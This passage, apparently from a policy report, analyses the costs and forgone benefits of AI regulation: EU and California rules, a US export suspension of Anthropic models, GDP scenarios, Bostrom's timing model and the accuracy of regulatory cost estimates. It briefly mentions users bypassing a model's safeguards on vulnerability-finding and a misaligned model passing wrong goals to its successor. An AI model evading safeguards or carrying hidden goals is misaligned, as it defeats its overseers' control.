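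The Omnibus became law in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment by 16 months, to December 2027. Postponing a cost saves much less than removing it. At a 3% discount rate, a company that spends €7,000 sixteen months later saves about €270, and it saves the whole €7,000 only if it retires the system before the new date. Users of these systems gain more, because they avoid 16 months of human oversight, which the Commission estimated would cost €5,000 to €8,000 a year. An appraisal of the delay should also count any harm the rules would have prevented in those months.

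The same law banned AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, from December 2, 2026. The European Parliament and the member states added this ban during negotiations, so the savings published with the Commission's proposal do not account for it. Neither appears to have published an estimate of the ban's cost.

It would have been feasible to estimate the cost of complying with the ban. An app built only to undress people in photos can comply by closing, which costs almost nothing. Most of the compliance cost would probably fall on companies with general image generators, if they have to add and test filters. An analyst could price that work with the Standard Cost Model. Many of these companies already block such images, so they would have little more to do.

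### California's two totals

The California Privacy Protection Agency twice estimated the cost of its rules on automated decision-making, which cover software that makes decisions about people in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. The agency issued them in a package with rules on cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments. In 2024 it estimated that the whole package would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. Only about $830 million of that was for automated decision-making, so quoting $3.5 billion as the cost of California's AI rules overstates it roughly fourfold.

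Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that even the first total was too low. They also doubted the benefits, most of which the agency expected to come from less cybercrime. Any such reduction would come from the cybersecurity audits, so it is little help in judging whether the rules on automated decisions are worth having.

In 2025 the agency narrowed the rules and lowered its cost estimates to about $1.2 billion for the package and $143 million for automated decision-making. The narrower rules cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, but not software that only assists a person. Labor and privacy groups objected that companies could now avoid the rules by keeping someone nominally in charge.

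Agency staff expected that about 90% of the businesses first covered by the rules on automated decisions would no longer be covered. The cost of those rules fell by 83%, so the average cost for each business still covered rose by about 70%. The total fell because fewer businesses had to protect people, not because the agency had found a cheaper way to protect the same people. A fair comparison of the two versions would also estimate the protection lost.

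### Why a ban looks cheap

Compliance cost is a reasonably good measure of the total cost of testing and paperwork rules, where most of the cost is doing the required work, but it is a poor measure of the cost of a ban. In the earlier example, ten makers of automatic dosing systems would spend $20 million a year on safety testing. Under a ban, they would spend nothing on compliance, but they and patients would lose $150 million a year. Comparing only compliance costs would make the ban look cheaper.

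The AI Act contains bans as well as requirements. The Commission proposed to prohibit AI that manipulates people in harmful ways, social scoring by public authorities, and some police use of live facial recognition in public places. It does not appear to have estimated the cost of any of these bans. The chapter on economic effects in its impact assessment has no figure for them, and the cost table attached to the scrutiny board's opinion covers only complying with requirements, verifying compliance and setting up authorities. The chapter on the environment does mention the bans, because they would save the energy that the prohibited systems would have used.

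The Commission might defend this by arguing that nobody should count the profits of a system that violates fundamental rights. It took that position on recruitment software that would be profitable only if the maker did not have to prevent discrimination against women. The argument is weaker for facial recognition, because the Commission evidently thought some uses had value. It rejected a complete ban because police might need the technology in limited cases, such as an imminent terrorist attack. The scrutiny board had asked the Commission to justify its choice of prohibited practices and to consider alternatives, and estimating the value of the lost uses would have helped with both.

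Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), a study for the British government, estimated the cost of banning some AI products under a law similar to the EU's. The consultancy counted the revenue that makers of prohibited products would lose and assigned those products no compliance cost. It assumed that the law would prohibit 3.25% of AI firms. Applying that share to its revenue forecasts gives a loss of about £370 million in 2023, rising to about £790 million in 2032. Frontier Economics concluded that prohibition would reduce the value of the AI market far more than any other part of the law.

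That conclusion depends on the 3.25%, which has little evidence to support it. Government officials rated each sector's risk, and the model then applied a prohibition rate of 10% to AI firms in high-risk sectors, 5% in medium-risk ones and 2% in low-risk ones. Because few AI firms work in the high-risk sectors, these rates prohibit about seven firms there and 46 in sectors officials rated low-risk. The EU's short list of banned practices is unlikely to prohibit more firms in low-risk sectors than in high-risk ones.

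Lost revenue also differs from the forgone benefit, and Frontier Economics used it only because it lacked the data for a better measure. At the 10% profit margin it assumed elsewhere in the model, £790 million of revenue yields only £79 million of profit.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) counted lost profit instead. It estimated that an EU-style law would cost Britain £7.6 billion over ten years, compared with £387 million for the government's preferred option of leaving AI to existing regulators. The EU-style law would cost an average of £888 million a year, or about €1 billion, which is twice the Commission's highest figure for compliance in the entire EU.

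The department included lost profits and business closures. It also assumed that 40% of the roughly 432,000 British businesses using AI would have to act, while the Commission treated the paperwork for users as negligible and left human oversight out of its total. The department valued the law's benefits at only £57 million, all from higher demand as public trust in AI grew. It described the reduction in harm and the losses to consumers from banned systems, but did not put a monetary value on either. The estimated net cost of £7.5 billion therefore excludes the reduction in harm, which is the main reason for the law.

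### Eighteen days without Fable 5

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on June 12, 2026, requiring the company to get a license before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

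The government was concerned that users could bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

Lutnick withdrew the license requirement on June 30, after 18 days (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). Some customers may have been without the models for less time, since Commerce had authorized release to certain trusted partners. Others were affected for longer, because Anthropic said the restored Fable 5 would fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, for some routine tasks, including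 coding and debugging (RANE, *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model*, 2026).

Commerce does not appear to have published an estimate of the suspension's cost. Executive Order 12866 requires analysis of rules that apply generally, and a letter to one company is not such a rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). Other agencies therefore had no formal opportunity to ask about the cost.

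The compliance cost was probably small. Anthropic had to switch off two models, answer customers and pay lawyers. Customers lost the difference in value between Fable 5 and whatever they used instead, which for many would have been Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. Little of the public's loss came from Mythos, because Anthropic had already been withholding it from general release for months, and the baseline should include that earlier restriction.

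A calculation based on customers' losses would miss some possible costs. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding back a finished model while its developer keeps using it internally widens the gap between what the developer can do and what everyone else knows about. Outside researchers can't study the model, and the public has less warning of what is coming. The essay concedes that delay also keeps the model from criminals and from rivals who would use it to speed up their own research. It considers the balance uncertain but leans towards release. It adds that the controls may also have slowed Anthropic's internal use of Fable, which would have narrowed the gap.

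The essay also mentions that the government restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but it gives no dates, legal basis or cost. The Fable 5 suspension is better documented, and its cost could still be estimated from Anthropic's records of which customers switched to Opus 4.8, which stopped working on a task and which came back in July.

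## Estimating the benefits given up

Economists have no customer records like Anthropic's for a capability that nobody has used. They can instead run trials of similar tools, ask people what they would pay, study delays to earlier technologies, or model the growth of the whole economy.

### Valuing a product nobody has bought

Trials of earlier models measure how much AI speeds up a task. To estimate the gain across the economy, an analyst multiplies the gain per task by the share of the economy's work that consists of such tasks, and by the share of those tasks for which people would use AI. A trial can't show how many firms will adopt the tool, or whether saving time on one step helps when the next step is still slow. This method also can't estimate the value of a capability that does something no worker does today, because there is no existing work to speed up.

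Even the gain per task is uncertain. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) takes its starting productivity gains of 35% to 57% from field trials and leading firms. It also cites an estimate from people's conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which implies that AI makes people about five times as productive on a task. That figure may be higher because conversations leave out the time people spend checking answers.

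Surveys can pick up value that sales figures miss. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers reported in 2019 that a typical American Facebook user would want roughly $40 or $50 to give up the free service for a month. Those users knew Facebook well, but people disagree about what AI can do for them. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026, about 30% expected AI to save no time on a task suited to it, while 49% expected it to cut the time by at least half. People who disagree this much about what a product does can't reliably say how much it is worth to them.

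Economists have estimated what people lost when earlier technologies were delayed. In 1997, for example, Jerry Hausman used data on mobile phone sales to estimate that regulatory delay had cost American consumers tens of billions of dollars a year. The Golden Rice estimates apply similar reasoning to years of life. These studies show that delay can cause large losses, but economists mostly study products that succeeded or that they expect to succeed, so an analyst who applied the average from such studies to a new capability would overstate the expected loss.

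Growth models cover the whole economy, including firms and customers that benefit indirectly. Their results follow from assumptions about AI that the models can't test.

### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute published scenarios by Korinek and colleagues that compare the US economy at the start of 2030 with one without AI that grows 2% a year. The institute belongs to an AI developer, which has an interest in the results.

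| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | | | |
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Results | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
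| Total factor productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, people use AI for 20% of the 20% of tasks it can affect, or 4% of all tasks. The 35% gain on each of those tasks is 0.30 on the model's logarithmic scale, and labor receives 60% of national income. Multiplying 0.04 by 0.30 and 0.60 gives the 0.7% rise in productivity. Higher productivity makes investment more profitable, so firms add equipment and data centers, which brings the rise in GDP to 1.6%.

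That extra capital is a reason not to count the whole rise in GDP as a benefit. Investors pay for the data centers with money they could have used elsewhere. If that money would have earned a normal return, the net gain is closer to the rise in productivity, which is roughly 40% of the rise in GDP in each scenario.

In the extreme scenario, total labor income is only 0.5% higher than it would be without AI, so the owners of capital receive almost all the extra output. Wages in office, professional and other "cognitive" occupations are 11.5% lower. A delay would therefore cost shareholders a great deal and workers as a group almost nothing. It would also postpone the rise in unemployment.

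Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. When they put the median survey answers into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario. The Congressional Budget Office's assumption of an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year is closest to the modest one. The model leaves out catastrophes, rapid advances in robotics and the value of AI that people use at home. It also stops at 2030, so it can't be used to estimate the long-run cost of a permanent ban.

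### Whether growth could exceed 10%

No advanced economy has sustained the growth rate in the extreme scenario. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that growth above 10% within 10 to 15 years is "extremely unlikely". They consider 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline, although they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving explosively.

If the economy grew 4.7% a year, people would be twice as rich in 15 years. At 16.6%, they would be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Someone who finds the hundredfold increase absurd should also doubt the 16.6% growth rate.

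Moll and Imas accept that standard economic theory allows such growth, because a shortage of workers no longer limits output if machines can replace them. But they think five conditions would all have to hold. AI would have to automate work quickly throughout the economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on what AI produces, rather than shift to personal services or to goods that need scarce materials. There would have to be buyers for the extra output and firms willing to invest in producing it. AI-driven cyberattacks would have to leave the gains intact. Finally, AI would have to automate research so thoroughly that technology improved explosively.

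If the five conditions were independent and each had an even chance of holding, there would be about a 3% chance that all five hold. They probably aren't independent, because an AI good enough to automate research would also help automate other work. Moll and Imas give no probability, but they have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They would probably lose that bet in the extreme scenario.

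### What a year's delay costs

In the simplest case, a temporary pause moves a scenario's whole path back in time. Let g(t) be the percentage by which AI raises GDP in year t, and let Y(t) be GDP without AI. After a one-year delay, the economy has only the gain that it would otherwise have had a year earlier, so the loss in year t is

L(t) = [g(t) − g(t − 1)] × Y(t).

In the modest scenario, GDP grows by 2.4% in the final year instead of 2%. That year accounts for 0.4 points of the 1.6% gain, so the gain a year earlier was 1.2%. i-SCOOP's *How AI could shape economic growth in 2030 according to Anthropic* puts GDP in this scenario at about $34.1 trillion, which implies about $33.5 trillion without AI. The same steps give the other rows.

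| Scenario | Gain at the start of 2029 | Gain at the start of 2030 | Loss in 2030 from a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.4% of GDP, or $135 billion |
| Substantial | 4.7% | 8.3% | 3.6% of GDP, or $1.2 trillion |
| Extreme | 15.8% | 32.4% | 16.6% of GDP, or $5.6 trillion |

After subtracting the cost of the extra capital, the net loss is perhaps $55 billion in the modest scenario and $2.2 trillion in the extreme one.

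The loss recurs for as long as the economy stays a year behind. If AI kept adding 0.4 points a year for ten years, the delay would cost about $135 billion a year, or $1.15 trillion in present value at 3%. If the gains leveled off at 1.6% in 2030, the delayed economy would catch up in 2031 and the losses would stop. The yearly losses would then add up to the final gain, so the delay would cost at most 1.6% of one year's GDP, or about $540 billion. If the extreme path leveled off in 2030, the limit would be about $11 trillion.

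The calculation assumes that development resumes exactly where it stopped and continues at the same pace. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a study of the timing of pauses, uses this assumption as a benchmark but points out that it fails because computing power keeps growing. A laboratory that waits a year has more of it when it resumes, so it can make up some of the lost time. A pause could also drive investors away and leave the economy more than a year behind. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of holding back open-weight AI, instead subtracts a fixed cost for each year of delay. This is easier to calculate, but it fits the extreme scenario badly, because there the loss from a year's delay increases as growth accelerates.

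An unlikely scenario can account for most of the expected loss. A 3% chance of the extreme scenario adds about $170 billion to the expected loss in 2030, more than the whole loss in the modest scenario. An appraisal should therefore show the loss in each scenario before combining them, so that readers who reject the 3% estimate can see the losses in the other scenarios.

### From all AI to one capability

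These figures are for a delay to all AI progress, and most restrictions cover much less. The analyst can multiply the loss by the share of AI's gains that the restricted capability would provide.

| Share of AI's gains that depend on the capability | Loss in 2030, modest | Loss in 2030, extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $135 million | $5.6 billion |
| 1% | $1.35 billion | $56 billion |
| 10% | $13.5 billion | $560 billion |

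The share is the hardest number in the calculation to defend, because analysts resort to one only when nobody can count the users or say what they would gain, and then there is little evidence for the share either. The estimate for the automatic dosing system didn't need a share, because the analyst could count the patients and value each one's use.

Developers' financial accounts don't help much in valuing a single capability, because a customer pays one subscription for a model that writes software, drafts letters and answers questions about chemistry. Usage records show how often people ask for each kind of help, but this may not reflect its value, since one useful answer about a drug could be worth more than a thousand drafted letters.

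The shares of different capabilities also don't add up to 100%. Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks complement each other, so slow progress on one limits the value of progress on others. If a drug company needs AI both to design molecules and to predict side effects, banning either capability might destroy most of the value of the other. But banning AI for predicting side effects would sacrifice little benefit if an older tool predicts them almost as well.

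The problem is worst for a capability that improves AI itself. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the scenarios, describes self-improving AI as a likely cause of the extreme scenario. If the Sanders-Casar bill's ban on systems that can automate AI research moved the economy from the extreme scenario to the substantial one, it would lower GDP in 2030 by about $8 trillion, even though AI researchers do a tiny share of the country's work. If the economy was headed for the modest scenario anyway, the ban might cost almost nothing. The model can't show which of these is right, because Korinek and colleagues build any gains from self-improvement into their productivity assumptions.

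### Overstated and overlooked benefits

People who build or sell a technology have reasons to expect a lot from it. Moll and Imas note that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested that AI could bring growth of 10–15% a year, and that Leopold Aschenbrenner, in an essay on superintelligence, wrote of 30% or more. Moll and Imas suspect motivated reasoning in some cases, but their main explanation is that people who watch AI transform their own work may assume the rest of the economy will change as fast.

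Promoters can also exaggerate the benefits of a new capability by assuming that nothing else would provide them. If a banned system would have cured a disease in 2032 and researchers with permitted tools would cure it in 2034, the ban delays the cure by two years.

Analysts can only value uses they have thought of. In the early 1980s, the consultancy McKinsey forecast for AT&T that the United States would have about 900,000 mobile phone subscribers in 2000, but the actual number was more than 100 million. A careful survey at the time would probably have missed most of this demand too, since few people could imagine a cheap phone that fitted in a pocket.

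These errors don't necessarily cancel out, because promoters' exaggeration is likely to matter most for uses they already advertise, while unforeseen uses matter most for general-purpose systems. An analyst might therefore lower a company's forecast for a narrow medical product but assume that a similar forecast for a general model leaves some benefits out.

### Delay measured in lives

Some of the largest benefits people expect from AI are medical, and GDP measures them poorly. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead uses years of life to measure the loss from delay, and favors developing superintelligence fairly soon.

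His analysis is "person-affecting", which here means that only people now alive count. On average they have about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would lead to treatments that keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. At that age about 0.07% of people die each year, and someone who faced that risk forever would live about 1,400 years on average. Suppose that launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once. The launch raises life expectancy if

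(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The 97% figure depends on the assumed gain in life expectancy. Bostrom calculates that if superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. A gain of two years would still be a great medical achievement, but by the same formula the highest acceptable risk would be less than 5%.

A government can also wait for safety research to lower the risk before it allows a launch, but some people die during the wait. Bostrom gives everyone the same yearly risk of death, and a life expectancy of 40 years makes that risk 2.5%. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as the risk of catastrophe, p, falls each year by more than

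2.5 × (1 − p) − 0.07 percentage points.

At a risk of 20%, this is about 1.9 percentage points. If research lowers the risk by a tenth each year, the risk falls by about 2 points in the first year, so waiting is worthwhile, but not for long. Bostrom's results include the following waiting times.

| Risk if launched now | No safety progress | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
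| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | Launch now | 15.5 years | 4.8 years |

Discounting future years of life at 3% lengthens some of these waits. At a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. At a 50% risk with no safety progress, the best choice changes from launching now to never launching.

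Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example if chips and algorithms kept improving during it and caused a sudden, riskier jump in capability when it ended.

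The 2.5% death rate overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of everyone alive. The real rate is lower than 2.5% because the world's population is fairly young and most deaths come late in life. At the real rate, waiting at a 20% risk is worthwhile if the risk falls by more than about half a percentage point a year. The best wait in the earlier example then grows from eight months to several years.

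Bostrom also considers what would happen if ordinary medicine greatly reduced death rates before the launch. People would then have reason to wait longer, in some cases much longer. He doesn't estimate how likely such progress is, although it affects how many more people would die under a ban on superintelligence. Such progress might also come from narrower AI systems that a ban would permit.

Other critics reject the person-affecting premise. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) that the paper ignores future generations, whom he and many others care about. Including them could reverse the conclusion. Bostrom himself found in earlier work that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely, because extinction would also prevent every later life. American regulators don't share the premise either. The 2003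 Circular A-4 lets agencies count effects on later generations and discount them at a lower rate.

Häggström also argues that the model replaces people's actual preferences with a calculation of their well-being. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent.

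One reader, commenting on an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argued that by the same reasoning every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Another answered that most people do care mainly about themselves and their living relatives, and that their spending, voting and falling birth rates show it. Bostrom replied that he doesn't regard the person-affecting view as correct on its own, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view. He added that the analysis can inform a decision regardless of who should make it.

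The paper's method is more useful for a government appraisal than its 97% figure. The method puts deaths during a delay and deaths from a catastrophe in the same units, and an analyst can replace the 1,400 years with a more defensible gain. Most capability restrictions need only a simpler calculation. If a banned diagnostic system would have saved 500 more lives a year than the alternatives, a two-year delay results in 1,000 more deaths.

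### Whether early release makes AI safer

Bostrom's plan to finish a system quickly and release it slowly assumes that the system does no harm while researchers study it. AI Futures Notes disputes this for AI that can do AI research. If a company uses a model with the wrong goals to build its successor, the successor may inherit those goals before anyone outside the company sees either model. A rule that delays only public release would not affect this stage, which is the most dangerous one. The essay recommends against delaying release unless the developer also slows development and internal use.

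Early release could improve safety in other ways. Outside researchers could use the best models in their safety work, and other people could use them to improve forecasts or negotiate agreements. More people would also have access to powerful AI, which makes it harder for a small group to use it to seize control. According to the essay, giving access to a few selected partners would probably provide only a small part of these benefits.

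AI Futures Notes judges that delaying release reduces misuse in the near term, has an unclear effect in the medium term, and is probably harmful in the long term, because society would have less practice defending itself. It also considers biological weapons a harder case than cyberattacks, because defenders have less of an advantage against them. The largest drawback of early release may be that rivals can use public models for their own AI research, though developers could try to block this, as Anthropic has begun to do.

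This argument rests on reasoning, since nobody has yet measured how much safer a release makes later models. It is strongest for a rule that stops sales but lets companies keep using their best models, and it hardly applies to a ban on development. An analyst who accepts the argument should subtract the lost safety from the harm that the restriction prevents, and should not also list it among the forgone benefits, because that would count it twice.

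## Correcting for known errors in advance estimates

Nobody can yet check the European Commission's cost estimates for the AI Act, because companies have not had to comply with the high-risk rules. Economists have checked the estimates for dozens of older rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety, by comparing what regulators predicted with what firms later spent. If those estimates tended to be too high or too low, an analyst could adjust new ones to compensate.

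Regulators have overestimated costs more often than underestimated them. But many of the overestimates occurred because firms did less than regulators expected, so the public also got less protection than expected.

### How far off the estimates were

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, consulted more than 50 experts and found 25 rules with both a regulator's advance estimate and a detailed later one. They generally called an advance estimate accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 12 rules, underestimated it for two and estimated it accurately for five. The researchers could not determine the accuracy of the other six estimates. (The abstract lists six underestimates, but that appears to be the count for cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution.) The journal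 version, published under the same title (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), covered 28 rules, with 15 overestimates and three underestimates.

Errors in cost per unit were less one-sided. The two federal agencies in the 1999 sample, EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), overestimated this cost for six rules and underestimated it for six. The overall tendency to overestimate came from regulators in California and abroad, who overestimated it for six of seven rules.

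*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) reviewed ten surveys of this kind. All ten contained more overestimates than underestimates, but the surveys are not all independent. The Office of Management and Budget, for example, took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues. In Europe, a British survey found overestimates for five rules out of eight. Another survey found that the advance estimate was at least double the later figure for four of the five EU environmental directives it covered. Dutch officials' estimate for eight sets of environmental rules, slightly over €12 billion in total, was only 13% too high, which the researchers attributed to good Dutch statistics.

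In *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, Morgenstern (2018) saw a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits across 34 comparisons from nine case studies.

| Comparison | Number | Too high | About right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, total cost | 19 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Harrington and colleagues, cost per unit | 25 | 12 | 7 | 6 |
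| Office of Management and Budget, cost | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| British rules, cost | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| EU directives, cost | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Morgenstern, cost | 12 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Morgenstern, benefits | 22 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Ten of the 12 estimates overstated costs, but nine of those ten come from two case studies, one of efficiency standards for five household appliances and one of a water treatment loan program in four states. Counting each case study once gives three overestimates and two underestimates, which suggests only a slight tendency to overestimate.

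In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) reviewed 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and could not say whether EPA's cost estimates are generally too high or too low. They could compare total costs with EPA's estimates for only three rules. EPA had probably overestimated the costs of two and was about right on the third, at least for its early years. They learned more about how firms complied. For ten of the 13 rules, firms did something different from what EPA had expected.

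### The phase-out of CFCs

People who expect a ban to be cheap often cite chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once widely used in refrigerators, car air conditioners and plastic foam, and as solvents. CFCs damage the ozone layer, and in September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut their use.

The research organization RAND had estimated the cost of such cuts in May 1986. According to Harrington and colleagues, who draw on work by the economist James Hammitt, RAND's overall estimate was too high. In 1986 nobody had a commercial process for making HFC-134a, yet from 1991 most new American cars used it in their air conditioners. RAND was more accurate about the solvent CFC-113, whose users relied less on new chemicals and more on switching to other solvents or changing their processes to need less.

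EPA published its own estimate in August 1988, with a high-cost and a low-cost scenario. In 1990 and 1991, when use had fallen by about half, CFC permit prices were close to the high-cost scenario, so the low-cost one was an underestimate. Governments had also sped up the phase-out, which left less time for cheaper substitutes to become available. Fraas and colleagues note that EPA had analyzed a 40% cut by 1994 and a 70% cut by 1998, but the United States achieved them by 1990 and 1993.

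The 1986 report, used in the table above, therefore overestimated the cost of the CFC phase-out, while the 1988 report's estimate was roughly accurate or too low. Chemical companies worked intensively on substitutes between the two reports. A ban on an AI capability that took effect the day the president signed it would leave no time for such work beforehand, so its early costs could be closer to the first estimate.

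### Why estimates go wrong

Unforeseen innovation is the best-known cause of overestimated costs. In 1974 OSHA set a strict limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a gas that causes liver cancer and is used to make PVC plastic. OSHA's technical consultant expected compliance to cost $1 billion. Within a year a company was selling a process that removed much of the gas during production, and the industry spent about a quarter of the estimate. The innovation can be simple. When US regulators set a limit for a pesticide residue in beef, they expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. The farmers took precautions and had to destroy only three cows.

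Regulators often leave innovation out on purpose, because they may have to show a court that firms can meet the rule with existing technology. Counting on innovation carries its own risk. As Harrington and Morgenstern (2004), in *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses*, recount, OSHA regulated emissions from coke ovens in much the same way as vinyl chloride, but the hoped-for inventions never came and the industry needed relief. EPA later assumed that refiners would soon be able to buy large amounts of ethanol made from grasses and farm waste. They could not, and in 2013 the price of the credits that refiners used to comply rose to as much as 15 times EPA's cost estimate. (Speculation probably pushed up the price, so it is an upper limit on the cost.)

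A wrong baseline contributed to errors for eight of the 13 rules that Fraas and colleagues reviewed, more than any other cause they identified. When Congress required power plants to cut sulfur dioxide in 1990, analysts estimated the cost without foreseeing that railroad deregulation would make low-sulfur coal cheaper to ship. This and other outside changes would have cut emissions by about two million tons even without the law. OSHA expected its limit on cotton dust to cost textile mills $280 million a year. The mills spent $83 million, largely because they were modernizing to compete with imports and the new machinery produced less dust.

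*Incomplete compliance* can make a rule seem cheaper than it would be if everyone fully complied. OSHA's consultant predicted that three steel companies would spend $91 million to meet the coke oven standard. They spent $5–7 million, mainly because they did not fully comply. When Sweden banned chlorinated solvents, the industry threatened to close plants and move abroad. Almost none closed, but the government exempted plants that made a third of the output.

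Industry cost estimates tend to be too high, but regulators depend on them because firms know their own costs best. A firm that opposes a rule has a reason to exaggerate. Even an honest firm has little reason to look for the cheapest way to comply until the rule is final, so it may quote the price of equipment already on the market. In 1994 the car industry expected California's low-emission standard to add $788 to the cost of making a car. The state estimated $114, and later found in a survey that the increase was $83. Firms also complain when a regulator's estimate is too low but rarely when it is too high, so low estimates are more likely to be corrected.

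Softening a rule after estimating its cost has a similar effect. A study of 12 EPA rules found that the agency had made cost-saving changes to all of them during drafting. Some changes came only days before publication, and Harrington and colleagues believe that agencies often left them out of the final cost estimate, though their evidence was anecdotal.

### Errors that inflate costs and benefits together

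Rules usually cost less than predicted. If this is because firms find a cheaper way to do the same thing, an analyst can lower the cost estimate and leave the benefits estimate unchanged. If it is because firms do less than the rule requires, or because there was less harm to remove in the first place, the benefits estimate should be lowered too.

In the earlier example, ten makers of automatic dosing systems would spend $20 million a year on safety testing. Suppose the testing would prevent six of the twelve deaths a year, a benefit of $60 million. The table shows two ways the cost could turn out to be $12 million.

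| | Cost | Benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance estimate | $20 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| Testing turns out 40% cheaper | $12 million | $60 million | $48 million |
| Only six of the ten makers test | $12 million | $36 million | $24 million |

Someone who looked only at spending could not tell these outcomes apart. Harrington and Morgenstern concluded that regulators had overestimated both costs and benefits mainly because rules were not fully implemented. Outdated data can also inflate both estimates. Several of the case studies that Morgenstern summarizes found that agencies had missed steps firms had already taken to reduce pollution, and so counted the cost of those steps and the cleaner air they produced as effects of the new rule. An AI regulator could easily repeat this mistake, because many AI developers already test their models.

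### Weaknesses in the evidence

The 1999 sample overrepresents rules that use market incentives, such as tradable permits or road charges. They made up eight of its 25 rules but only a tiny share of all regulation. Harrington and colleagues suggest that economists study such rules because prices are easy to observe and because they like the approach. Regulators had overestimated costs for seven of these eight rules.

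Excluding those eight leaves eight overestimates of total cost and two underestimates. In four of the remaining overestimates, compliance differed substantially from what the agency had assumed. The other four are OSHA rules on workplace exposure, issued between 1972 and 1987. Those four rules are a narrow basis for a general claim that regulation costs less than expected, and an even narrower one for a claim about AI.

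The sample also contains only rules that governments adopted. If exaggerated cost estimates led officials to drop other rules, nobody could observe those errors, and the true tendency to overestimate would be stronger than the studies show. EPA, the agency being assessed, also partly funded the 1999 study and employed two of the 2021 review's three authors.

Simpson, also an EPA economist, found two statistical problems in how people read these surveys. A majority of overestimates doesn't prove that the estimates are biased. Suppose the total cost is the number of firms multiplied by the cost per firm, and each of these is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to twice its expected value. An estimate equal to the average outcome is unbiased, yet about 60% of outcomes will be below it, because a few very expensive ones pull up the average. This could explain the Office of Management and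 Budget's 16 overestimates and 12 underestimates, but it would rarely produce a split as uneven as 12 to two.

Averaging the ratio of estimate to outcome is also misleading. Suppose an analyst estimates a cost of 100, and the outcome is equally likely to be 50 or 150. The estimate is right on average, but the ratio is 2 in one case and 0.67 in the other. These average 1.33, which makes the estimate look a third too high. Dividing the outcome by the estimate avoids the problem, because the ratios are then 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1.

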